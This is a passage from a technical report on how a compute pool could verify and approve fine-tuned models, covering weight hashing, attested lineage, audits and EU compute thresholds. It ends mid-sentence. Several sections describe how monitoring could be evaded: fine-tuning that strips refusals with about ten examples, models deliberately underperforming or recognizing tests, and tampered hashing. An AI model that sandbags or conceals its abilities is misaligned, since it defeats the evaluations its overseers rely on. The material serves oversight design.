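Each of the 1,000 adapters can combine with 999 others, which gives 499,500 pairs after halving the total to avoid counting each pair twice. The longest list is easy to store because its 1.5 million hashes take up only 48 MB, but testing the models is harder. At one hour per pair, one machine would need 57 years to test the pairs in just one format.

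Keeping adapters separate leaves the list at 1,003 entries even if the loader allows two at a time. But the pool would then run combinations nobody had tested, and two adapters that are harmless alone may be harmful together. Customers may also want to blend adapters in different proportions, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, which makes the number of possible merged models practically unlimited. A cautious pool would allow one separate adapter at a time and require approval for any other combination.

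Public collections give an idea of how many derived models people make. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. People were publishing between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), but its figure may include models published elsewhere.

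Many derived models come from people other than the original developer. The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derived models. The number of repositories listed as using GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, grew by 464% in seven months, according to news.baeke.info (2026). A list that accepted only files signed by the original developer would exclude every conversion made by anyone else. Some of those conversions should be excluded, because a conversion can include other changes. One of the popular models on Hugging Face's page in October was a quantized Qwen image model with "Uncensored" in its name and about 2.2 million downloads.

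A provider would need approval only for the models its customers want to run, so an approving body wouldn't have to test all three million.

But public figures leave out private models. Jin and colleagues report that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone. These customers may not want to send their weights to an approving body, and many would want to use a new version within hours of training it.

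### How often should a server measure again?

A new attestation only signs the values the registers already hold, so detecting a change to the weights in memory requires hashing them again. Chantasantitam and colleagues timed both steps on a machine with Intel TDX and an H100. Producing the attestation took about one second, and hashing the 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B weights took about 27 seconds.

How much the 27 seconds matters depends on how often the model is hashed. In the researchers' tests, hashing it for a single question increased the total time from 15 seconds to 43. Hashing it once for a session of 50 questions increased the total from 227 seconds to 256, so measurement took up about 11% of the session.

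At the same speed, hashing the 140 GB model would take about 4 minutes 14 seconds. Doing this once a day would take up 0.3% of the time, once an hour 7%, and every ten minutes 42%. A 66 MB adapter would take about an eighth of a second, so it is practical for a loader to hash an adapter every time it loads one.

These percentages don't translate directly into lost service, because the main processor can hash one copy of the weights while the GPU answers requests from another. But a hash of the copy in main memory doesn't verify the copy in the GPU. The GPU can hash its own memory, but this takes time away from its other work. In AFTUNE, the GPU divides each table into chunks and hashes many of them at once, then the main processor combines the results. Training stops until the hashing is finished.

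Chantasantitam and colleagues measure data only once if it stays in the VM's protected memory, because the host can't alter it there. They measure data on a disk each time the program reads it. By this reasoning, hashing M's weights every hour adds no protection against the provider's hypervisor. It could reveal a fault in the software inside the VM, such as a bug that lets one customer's request overwrite part of the model. It is much less useful if an intruder has taken over the hashing program, since that program could hash the clean copy on the disk and report that result instead.

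Spot checks could find large changes with a fraction of the computation. Merging an adapter into M would alter about 8.6% of the 4 KB blocks in the hash tree. If the verifier picked 50 blocks at random and the server checked them in GPU memory, the chance of missing the merge would be about 1%, and the server would have to hash only 200 KB. The weights would need to have the same layout in GPU memory as on disk, which many serving programs don't preserve. A 50-block check would also almost certainly miss an edit to 100 blocks out of 34 million. Neither a spot check nor a full hash of the base weights would find an adapter stored in a separate part of memory.

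For a server that isn't meant to train models, a sensible schedule might be to hash the base model when it loads, hash every adapter each time it loads, and send the verifier a new report every few minutes. The operator could also hash the GPU's full memory once a day at a quiet time. The loader's checks would provide most of the protection because they happen before a model or adapter serves any requests, whereas a nightly hash might find a problem only after 20 hours of service.

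## How can a fine-tuned model be admitted without listing every hash?

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes the approved model M on old claim letters one morning and wants to serve the result, N, from the pool that afternoon. N's hash can't be on the approved list, because N didn't exist when the approving body last signed the list. The approving body could test N and add its hash, but it would have to do this for every customer and every new version, and testing a model takes far longer than adding a hash. The alternative is to admit N on other evidence.

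The table compares four ways to do this by what the verifier would have to trust.

| Rule | What the pool checks | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a signer | A signature on N | The signer's judgement and its care with the key |
| Attest a property | A signed report that N has a certain property | The program that measured the property, and whoever decided that the property was enough |
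| Approve adapters separately | The hashes of M and of the adapter | Whoever tested the adapter, and the loader that applies it |
| Require measured fine-tuning | A lineage record that connects N to M | The fine-tuning program, the hardware it ran on, and the rules about data and settings |

Every rule still needs a list, but the list can contain signers or programs, which change much less often than models.

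### Approving a signer

Under a signer rule, the loader accepts any model with a valid signature from an approved party. If the insurer is approved, it can sign N at 2 p.m. and start serving it a few minutes later without asking anyone.

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice for ordinary software. It uses Intel's SGX, an older relative of TDX that isolates a single program (an enclave) instead of a whole virtual machine. An SGX report contains a hash of the enclave's initial memory and a hash of the signer's public key. A verifier can check the memory hash and accept one exact version, or check only the key hash and accept everything the signer has signed or will sign in the future.

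For models, this means a signature shows who vouched for N but not how it was made or tested. If an employee of the insurer signs the unapproved model U, by mistake or for money, the loader will admit U. The approving body could limit the insurer's certificate to models derived from M, but a signature alone can't show that N came from M, so the limit would depend on the insurer's honesty.

Whether this is acceptable depends on who distrusts whom. A provider enforcing its own terms of service has a contract with the insurer and can close the insurer's account. A regulator that suspects providers and customers of cooperating would gain little by giving either a signing key. It would want an independent tester to sign, and the insurer would then have to hand over N and wait for the signature. Duddu and colleagues mention a service of this kind at Hugging Face, which computes test results for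 a submitted model and signs them. They point out that such a certifier can vouch only for what it can compute itself, and its signature can't show how the model was trained.

Withdrawing a signer also blocks the legitimate models it signed. If the insurer's key leaks after it has signed 400 models, the approving body can block all 400 by revoking one certificate, but it then has to work out which were legitimate.

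### Attesting a property instead of a configuration

Engineers already faced a similar problem with ordinary software, because every patch changes a measurement. Chantasantitam and colleagues trace one answer to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who proposed attesting a computer's properties instead of its exact configuration. The verifier gets a signed measurement from the machine, checks with a trusted authority which measurements have the required property, and accepts the machine if its measurement is among them.

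Suppose a verifier wants every server to have a certain security fix, and the authority knows that the kernels with hashes 65, 66 and 71 contain it. When the vendor releases kernel 72, the authority adds it to the set. The verifier's policy stays the same because it only requires the fix, but somebody still has to examine each kernel. Applying this directly to fine-tuned models would just move the approving body's backlog to the trusted authority.

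The later version for machine learning avoids the backlog because a measured program works out the property itself. The program hashes its inputs, runs a computation, hashes the output and has the hardware sign the result. The verifier needs a reference value for the program but not for each model it handles.

Duddu and colleagues built Laminator, an early system of this kind. It has separate enclaves for measuring a dataset, training a model, testing a model and running one. The training enclave reads the data, the model's design and the training settings, trains the model, and issues a report with the hashes of all three inputs and of the finished model. The verifier keeps a table that links each enclave's hash to the kinds of claim it accepts from that enclave, so it won't accept even a genuine report from the testing enclave as evidence about training.

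A program can hash a dataset, but it can't compute some facts a verifier may want to know, such as whether the owner obtained the data lawfully. Laminator lets outside organizations add signed certificates about such facts. Duddu and colleagues also propose certificates for new enclaves, so that verifiers wouldn't need a software update for each one. This combines the property rule with the signer rule, because the verifier trusts whoever certifies the enclaves. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the accepted enclaves into the verifier's code.

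Laminator showed that the approach works on the main processor for small models, with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is more than 500 times as large as the biggest of them.

### Approving adapters separately

If the insurer used LoRA, N is M plus a small adapter file. The loader can check M against the list and then check the adapter. This rule still needs one entry per adapter, so it reduces the approving body's work but doesn't eliminate it. It also makes test results easier to interpret, because the tester can switch the adapter off and see what it changed.

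The insurer may not want the provider to see its adapter, and its customers may not want either company to see their questions. Li and colleagues designed their TDX adapter service for this situation. The adapter's owner and the client each decide separately whether to trust its confidential VM:

1. The VM starts from a fixed, read-only image. The start-up process measures the kernel, the image and the boot settings.
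2. The owner and the client each open their own encrypted connection to the VM and send a fresh challenge.
3. For each of them, the VM obtains a hardware-signed report. The report data is a hash of the challenge, the connection's public key, the session, the person's role, the service's identity and the start-up log.
4. If the owner is satisfied, it sends the key that decrypts the adapter. The service checks the adapter's identity and confirms that its 392 tables have the expected shapes.
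5. If the client is satisfied, it sends a prompt and gets the answer over the same connection.

Including the connection's public key in step 3 stops the provider from running one honest VM, copying its report, and showing the copy to a client connected to a different machine.

Li and colleagues tested the checks by starting two tampered versions. One had a modified program that still reported the original program's name, and the other had different boot settings. The measurements exposed both before anyone sent a key or a prompt, regardless of the name the service reported.

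Over 12 separate starts and 1,152 timed requests, the protected service took 0.94% longer than the same model running directly in the same VM, with a 95% interval of 0.64% to 1.26%. The connection and other wrapping accounted for roughly 11 milliseconds of an average request, which took about 1.4 seconds. Both versions ran inside TDX, so the 0.94% excludes any slowdown from TDX itself. The model was also tiny and ran on an ordinary processor. If a GPU server answered in a tenth of a second, the same 11 milliseconds would be about a tenth of the total.

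The protected and direct versions gave identical answers on all 400 test conversations, from which the model had to extract hotel and restaurant bookings. When a GPU ran the base model with 16-bit weights and the VM ran it with 4-bit weights, only 310 of the 400 answers matched, although the scores were close, at 62% and 60% exactly right. An approving body that tests an adapter with one format of the base model should therefore not assume that the results apply to other formats.

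For use in a pool, the service mainly lacks a body that approves adapters. The owner and the client approve the service, and if both wanted a harmful adapter, the service would protect it from everyone else. The approving body would have to fix the list of acceptable adapters in the measured image or have the loader fetch that list, and it would need access to each adapter for testing.

*LORENC* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the base model's weights into its authorized adapters, so the base produces nonsense without one of them. This protects the base model from unauthorized users, but it doesn't stop a pool from running a different base.

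### Fine-tuning inside a measured environment

Under the fourth rule, the pool could accept N as a descendant of M if a trusted program did the fine-tuning and recorded that it started from M. Nobody would need to have seen N before.

PAL\*M, the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues designed, is the most complete version of this so far. Duddu is among its designers, and it extends Laminator to large language models and GPUs. It covers what its designers call weight optimizations, meaning any change to a finished model's weights, such as fine-tuning, quantization or pruning (removing weights). The claim to prove has this form, with optional items in square brackets:

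N = Opt(M, tokenizer, settings, [adapter, data])

Opt is the method, which the program picks from a fixed set of known functions. The evidence for the claim is a signed report that binds these hashes together:

h(N), h(M), h(tokenizer), h(settings), h(method), [GPU report, h(adapter), h(data)]

The adapter in the list is an existing one that the run starts from. The adapter and data are both optional because a quantization run may need neither.

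Without the hash of M, an operator could put U through the approved program and claim that the output descended from M. Without a record of the method, a verifier couldn't tell a quantized copy from a retrained one. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step can move the weights. A stranger couldn't learn what the data contained from its hash, but if somebody later found that a dataset was poisoned, the approving body could use the hash to find every model trained on it.

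A run goes like this:

1. Somebody asks for a fine-tuning run and supplies the files, or says where to find them, along with a challenge. The host saves the files on its ordinary disk.
2. A confidential VM, whose image the processor measured at launch, reads the files into protected memory and hashes them there.
3. The VM obtains an attestation from the GPU and trains the model, using an encrypted connection between the two.
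4. The VM hashes the new weights and puts the hashes, the challenge and the name of the operation into its report data.
5. The hardware signs the report. The person who asked for the run can now show it to any number of verifiers.

The verifier may not look at the report until weeks later, so it usually can't supply the challenge itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead.

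### Hashing data that arrives in random order

A large training dataset often stays on disk, outside protected memory, and the training program reads its records in random order. The host could change a record after the VM had checked the file, so the VM has to hash each record as it reads it. But if the VM combined the hashes the way a measurement register does, the result would depend on the order in which it read the records.

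PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together, so their order doesn't affect the result. Suppose three records have the hashes 12, 35 and 50, and we use the earlier toy arithmetic (divide by 97 and keep the remainder). Multiplying in that order gives 12 × 35 = 420, which leaves 32, and then 32 × 50 = 1,600, which leaves 48. Multiplying in the order 50, 12, 35 leaves 18 and then also 48. If the host replaces the record whose hash is 50 with one whose hash is 51, the result is 80. The real system divides by a 2,048-bit prime.

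Each record's hash also covers its position in the dataset, so if the program asks for record 7 and the host returns record 3, the final value will be wrong. The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once. For partial reads, the designers suggest a hash tree like the one that protects M's disk.

### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran PAL\*M in a TDX virtual machine with 128 GB of memory and one H100 GPU with 94 GB. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on a public set of about 52,000 instructions and answers, and quantized the largest model. They averaged five runs of each experiment. The overhead in the table is the extra time as a share of the total.

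| Model and task | Where the data was | Time without measurement | Time with measurement | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Protected memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LoRA | Protected memory | 325.3 min | 325.6 min | 0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LoRA | Disk | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-Mini, LoRA | Protected memory | 169.7 min | 169.9 min | 0.2% |
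| Phi-4-Mini, LoRA | Disk | 168.2 min | 170.5 min | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, quantization | No data needed | 12.9 min | 13.5 min | 4.8% |

The paper reports an overhead of 2.27% for Phi-4-Mini with its data on disk, but the times it lists work out to about 1.4%. Both figures are small. Quantization has the highest percentage overhead only because the task is short.

Measuring the data record by record added two to eight minutes to these runs, but only about half a minute or less when the data was kept in memory. This dataset used less than 90 MB of memory, so the insurer would have no reason to leave its letters on disk. Run times without measurement also varied more than the time that measuring added. Without measurement, Gemma took 37 minutes longer with its data on disk than in memory.

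The baseline is the same TDX machine, so the comparison leaves out the overhead of confidential computing. A company that now fine-tunes on ordinary servers would take on that overhead as well.

Model size is a more serious limit. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in the GPU's memory, but M is 140 GB and the GPU has 94 GB. They suggest quantizing models that are too large. At 8 bits M would take up 70 GB, leaving 24 GB for everything else that training needs, and the pool would then need evidence that the 8-bit version came from M. They leave training across several machines to future work because the verifier would have to combine many reports, some of which might come from corrupted machines.

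The designers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. It confirmed that, under their assumptions, an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay a report. The designers treat the GPU and the VM as a single trusted unit and leave side channels (leaks through timing or power use) to other defences. They also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU, although a provider that owns the machines could attempt them.

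### A chain from M to the pool

With such a system, the approving body can replace "N is on the list" with "N descends from a model on the list by permitted steps". It would approve the hash of M, the image of the fine-tuning VM, and the permitted methods and settings. The insurer's afternoon would then go as follows:

1. The insurer starts the approved fine-tuning image and gives it M and the claim letters.
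2. The VM trains N and issues a signed report with the hashes of both models.
3. The insurer sends the report to the pool's verifier. The verifier checks the hardware's signature, the image and the GPU, finds M's hash on the approved list, and confirms that the rules allow the method and settings.
4. The verifier signs a short lineage record stating that N's hash is acceptable as a descendant of M.
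5. The loader on server 12 hashes N, compares the result with the record and loads the model.

Nobody has to protect N between steps 2 and 5, because if someone altered the file on its way to the server, its hash would no longer match. The insurer must check that the report covers the file it plans to use. If the report has the hash of a merged model and the insurer uploads the adapter as a separate file, the loader will reject it.

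A chain can have several links. The table uses two-digit hashes again, and only M, with the hash 31, is on the approved list.

| Step | Hash before | Hash after | Signed report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer fine-tunes M | 31 | 64 | Yes |
| The insurer quantizes the result | 64 | 22 | Yes |
| A contractor fine-tunes model 64 on its own workstation | 64 | 47 | No |
| The insurer quantizes the contractor's model | 47 | 83 | Yes |

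When the verifier receives model 22, it finds the report with model 22 as its output and sees that the model was quantized from model 64. The report for model 64 shows that it was produced from model 31, which is on the list, so the verifier accepts model 22.

For model 83, the verifier traces the chain back to model 47 and finds no record of where 47 came from. The report on the last quantization is genuine, and the approved program worked as intended, but it was applied to a model of unknown origin. Model 47 might be a harmless version of the insurer's model or it might be U under another name, and no later step inside a measured environment can establish which.

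The insurer could ask the approving body to test model 83 and list its hash, or it could repeat the fine-tuning inside the approved image using the contractor's data and settings. The repeated run would probably give slightly different weights because of rounding, but the insurer can serve the new model instead of the contractor's. In PAL\*M's tests, such a run took three to six hours for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Repeating weeks of training would be much less attractive.

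Lineage records also help with withdrawing approval. If the approving body takes M off the list, every chain that ends at M fails at once. If it finds a flaw in the fine-tuning image, it can look up which models that image produced.

The chain proves that the fine-tuned model descends from M, but not that it is safe. If the insurer fine-tuned M on instructions for defrauding its customers, the resulting model would have an equally valid record. Limiting the number of training steps or the size of the adapter wouldn't reliably prevent this. The approving body could accept only known datasets, but then the insurer couldn't train on its private letters.

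A measured program could screen the letters instead. PAL\*M can attest that a dataset is the output of a particular preparation program, and in principle that program could be a filter that removes harmful examples. The approving body could then confirm that the filter ran without having to read the letters itself. In PAL\*M's test of ordinary data preparation, measurement took up 0.4% of the total time with the data in memory and 38% with the data on disk, because each record needed so little other work. A filter will miss some harmful data, so the approving body might also want an attested safety test of N.

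### Auditing a run on ordinary GPUs

Many providers couldn't use PAL\*M for their larger jobs, because their models don't fit on one GPU or their chips have no confidential mode. AFTUNE, the spot-checking system from Jin and colleagues, works on such hardware because only the checking runs in a protected environment.

AFTUNE divides a training run into a grid of layers and steps. If a model has 32 layers and trains for 128 steps, grouping the layers in fours and the steps in eights gives 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. The provider saves and hashes only the data that passes between blocks, so checking one block means repeating eight training steps for four layers.

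Jin and colleagues argue that hashes produced by the suspected party are still useful because each block must start from what its neighbour produced, and so on back to the published hash of the base model and the customer's own training data. A provider that falsifies one block either leaves a mismatch at its edge or has to falsify the neighbour too.

Large models need more memory than a protected environment has, and training there is slow, so Jin and colleagues don't simply train inside one. Their enclaves had at most 16 GB. ViT-Large, an image model, was small enough to fit, but training it entirely in an enclave on the CPU took 211 seconds instead of 7. PAL\*M avoids most of this slowdown by using a GPU with a confidential mode, but the model still has to fit in that GPU's memory.

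LoRA reduces AFTUNE's overhead, but by less than the small size of an adapter suggests. For 2,048 training examples, recording increased the training time of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.1 to 52.8 seconds (17%) and that of Qwen3-14B from 79.7 to 90.7 seconds (14%). The provider had to store about 118 GB and 152 GB respectively. Most of this is the intermediate results that pass between layers, which are as large for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. The adapters take up very little of it, and saving their weights less often made almost no difference. At the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the 52,000 examples in PAL\*M's experiment would need about 3 TB.

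Checking one block of the Llama run took 34 seconds, so an auditor who checked all 128 would need about 73 minutes of enclave time to verify 45 seconds of training, although several enclaves could share the work.

Checking fewer blocks takes less work, but the chance of catching a cheating provider depends on how much of the run the cheat affects. If the provider skips half of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 99% of the time. If it changes a tenth of the weights at a single step, it may affect only one block, and an auditor who checks half of the blocks has a 50% chance of finding it. Smaller blocks raise this to 75% but take more work to record. An auditor who expects a particular attack can do better by choosing which blocks to check. When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks at random gave a 36% chance of detection, while checking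 10% of the blocks that receive data gave a 98% chance.

A pool would also need the approving body, rather than the customer, to do the checking. AFTUNE assumes an honest customer and a suspect provider, but if the insurer and the provider both want to sneak in an unapproved model, the insurer won't audit anything. The provider would have to send its hashes to the approving body before that body chose which blocks to check, and the body would also need the hash of the training data. Even a complete audit would show only that the provider trained M on that data as agreed. An audit also wouldn't help with the contractor's model 47, because nobody recorded that run while it was happening.

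PAL\*M looks like the better choice for a model that fits on one confidential GPU, because it covers the whole run and adds far less time. The two teams used different GPUs, data and settings, though, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. AFTUNE is more useful for runs spread over many ordinary GPUs, if the approving body accepts a chance of missing something.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

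A zero-knowledge proof that a certain training procedure produced N from M would be the strongest evidence of descent if it were practical to generate, because the verifier wouldn't have to trust Intel, Nvidia or a measured VM.

So far, published systems handle either small models or small parts of large ones. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, that took 72 seconds for one pass through about 262,000 records. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an image classifier that is tiny compared with language models. For language models, Jin and colleagues mention VeriLoRA, which proves only LoRA fine-tuning because proofs for all of a model's weights would take too much computation.

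Training on the insurer's 50,000 letters in batches of 16 would take 3,125 steps. At 15 minutes a step, the proof would take more than a month, even if M were as small as VGG11.

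## When should a modified model need a new approval?

A lineage record shows where the insurer's model N came from, but not how N behaves. N could have a perfect record back to the approved model M and still have stopped refusing dangerous requests, while the contractor's model 47, which has no record at all, could behave exactly as M does.

An approving body has reason to care about both the behaviour of a modified model N and its descent from the approved model M. It approved M after testing M's behaviour, so it needs some reason to believe the results still apply to N. Ancestry is part of that reason. Any test samples only a little of what a model can do, and a model that started as M and went through a known process has had fewer chances to pick up something the test would miss. How strong this evidence is depends on how much a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

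### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals because it changes the weights they depend on. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. Ten harmful training examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary training sets with no harmful intent behind them also weakened the safeguards, though less. An approving body therefore can't rely only on filtering harmful examples out of the insurer's letters.

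That experiment used models from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently, but more recent assessments still treat the problem as unsolved. Ansari concluded in September 2026 that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls the hosting platform runs outside it can persist. This is a judgement based on a survey of mechanisms, not a new experiment. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that people who modify a model can also make it more capable, so rules that bind only the original developer may fail.

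The approving body should therefore record which safeguards its approval of M relied on. If it relied on refusals trained into the weights, N needs new evidence. If it relied on a separate program that screens requests and answers, and that program is part of the measured image, the program will still be there after the insurer changes the weights.

### Four rules applied to five changes

An approving body could require a new approval for every change, for changes above a compute threshold, for changes made outside an approved process, or after a failed test. The table applies each rule to five changes to M. The "approved image" is the measured environment for fine-tuning, and the compute threshold is a third of M's original training compute.

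| Change to M | Every change | Above the compute threshold | Outside an approved process | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator splits M's file into smaller files | New approval | None | None, if an approved program splits it | None |
| The insurer fine-tunes M on claim letters in the approved image | New approval | None | None | Only if the test finds a problem |
| A contractor does the same on a workstation | New approval | None | New approval | Only if the test finds a problem |
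| A customer trains away M's refusals in the approved image | New approval | None | None | New approval, if the test covers those refusals |
| The developer trains M on 6 trillion more tokens in an approved process | New approval | New approval | None | Only if the test finds a problem |

A pool that lists exact hashes requires approval for every change, because its loader blocks any file whose hash isn't listed. This rule catches every change to the weight files, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose 200 customers each update a model once a month and each approval takes eight hours of staff time. The approving body would need 19,200 hours a year, or about a dozen full-time reviewers, and many of them would be examining models that behave just as the previous version did. Customers would also have a reason to postpone updates, including ones that fix a safety problem.

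Even this rule doesn't cover changes outside the weights. Ansari points out that a model can gain abilities when its operator lets it reason for longer, picks the best of many answers, or gives it tools and a memory. M could therefore become more capable than the approving body expected with the same weights.

Checking the process is much less work for the approving body, because the verifier can read the lineage record automatically. Most of the work falls on customers, who have to fine-tune in the approved image. The rule needlessly requires a review of the contractor's harmless model, and it wrongly admits the model whose refusals a customer has trained away, because that customer used the approved program.

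Only a test of behaviour can tell the insurer's ordinary fine-tuning from the customer's harmful fine-tuning. A weaker test will make more errors, and some failures will come to light only after people have used the model. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press article, reports that the European Commission's AI Office explained in July 2026 that data on how people use a model can inform the assessment of its risks, alongside tests from before its release. A pool could similarly treat a serious incident as a failed test and send the model back for review.

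### The EU's one-third test

The EU's rules for general-purpose models use a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, a company that puts such a model on the market must document it and, if the model is among the most advanced, must also assess and reduce its risks. The Act calls this company the model's "provider", which is a different role from a compute provider's. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies the model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this.

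Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). The guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change, so the modifier counts as the provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

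Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. If M's 70 billion parameters were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the insurer has 50,000 claim letters with an average of 200 tokens, or 10 million tokens in total. Training on each letter once takes:

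6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

This is one 500,000th of the threshold. The insurer would need 5 trillion tokens of letters to reach it. Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with about ten examples. Ten examples of 500 tokens each would be one billionth of the threshold.

Compute is a rough guide to how much a model could have learned. But fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing may teach it very little, because the model already had the dangerous knowledge. Lowering the compute threshold enough to catch fine-tuning on ten examples would also catch practically every customer's fine-tuning, so the pool would be back to approving every change.

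If modifiers don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. M would normally fall into the lower category, so an insurer that knew nothing about M's training would face a threshold 63 times lower than one that knew the compute. The insurer's fine-tuning would still be about 8,000 times below that lower threshold.

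The guidelines serve a different purpose, which is to set out who has to document a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, so this isn't necessarily a mistake in them. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who crosses it generally has to document only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that come with such a model.

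The threshold also applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this rule, a pool would never require a new approval for updates by M's developer, although those updates could weaken M's refusals as easily as a customer's could. It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes one through the developer's online service, the guidelines call for a case-by-case decision, in which control over the weights may be an important factor.

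The test appears unchanged as of late 2026. The European Commission's publication page dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2025 and lists no revised version, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

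The guidelines also contain a better pattern for a pool. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model shouldn't be classed as a systemic-risk model. If the European Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when any fact behind the decision changes substantially. An approving body could similarly base each approval on stated facts, such as M's refusal rate on a certain test, and require a new approval when one of them no longer holds for N.

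### Binding a test result to a model

To use facts of this kind, the verifier needs evidence that somebody tested N itself and reported the score honestly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that provides this evidence. The system also deals with the problem that the model's owner doesn't want to hand over the weights and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the owner could train the model on them.

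Both sides send their files to a protected environment:

1. The environment starts from a published image, and the model's owner and the auditor each check its attestation. The owner then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
2. The environment decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model's code nor the auditor's can tamper with the measurements.
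3. It produces one overall score and a signed report that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
4. It publishes the score and the report in a public log, then shuts down.

When somebody later serves the model, a second protected environment downloads the report, hashes the weights it received and stops if the hash differs from the tested one. It can also sign each answer with the prompt, the model's hash and the score, so a user who gets a harmful answer has evidence to show a regulator.

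The signature in step 3 should cover the score. Schnabl and colleagues describe it that way, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. If an implementation followed the pseudocode literally, someone could attach a better score to a genuine report.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolate a virtual machine on an ordinary processor and have no GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantized to 4 bits to save memory. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries of news articles, and toxic conversations. They also ran the prompts without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, and on an Nvidia L40S GPU with the model at 16 bits.

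| | Enclave | Processor without an enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave made the processor only about 10% slower, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger rented machine. Compared with the GPU, the enclave was about 110 times slower and 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in the table give that ratio for the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't build one.

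The lower multiple-choice score comes mainly from the 4-bit weights and a shorter limit on how much text the model could process at once. The design lets a developer test a quantized copy and deploy the full model, with a signed record connecting the two, which helps when the full model doesn't fit in the protected environment. But the gap of 7.5 percentage points suggests that a pool should admit only the exact version that was tested.

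### What a passed test leaves open

A genuine report proves that a specific program ran specific questions on a specific model and calculated the score. It doesn't prove that the questions were good. N could answer every toxic prompt politely and still help an employee deceive customers about their claims, because the test didn't cover this. It could also behave differently in another language, with another system prompt or with access to tools.

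A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as one reason audits can mislead. A model that hides its dangerous abilities will pass a test that looks for them. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a customer to train N for the test, but N might still recognize that it is being tested.

Chance also affects which models pass. A measured toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic answers out of 500, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 4.1%. Suppose the approving body fails any model that gives more than 15 toxic answers. A model whose true rate is 2.4% would fail about 15% of the time, and one whose true rate is 4% would pass about 15% of the time. If the customer with the worse model could submit five slightly different versions, each tested on new questions, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one would pass.

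The approving body can reduce these errors by asking more questions, limiting the number of attempts and recording failures as well as passes. The host could hide a bad result by disconnecting the test environment before it publishes the result, so the pool should make the customer register each attempt in advance and count an attempt without a result as a failure.

It would also help to give M and N the same questions. If M gives 12 bad answers and N gives 20, the approving body can examine the questions that only N failed. Those questions are more informative than either total, and by comparing the two models the body avoids having to choose one pass mark for all base models.

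### Requiring a test for each derived model

A pool could add such a test to the insurer's afternoon like this:

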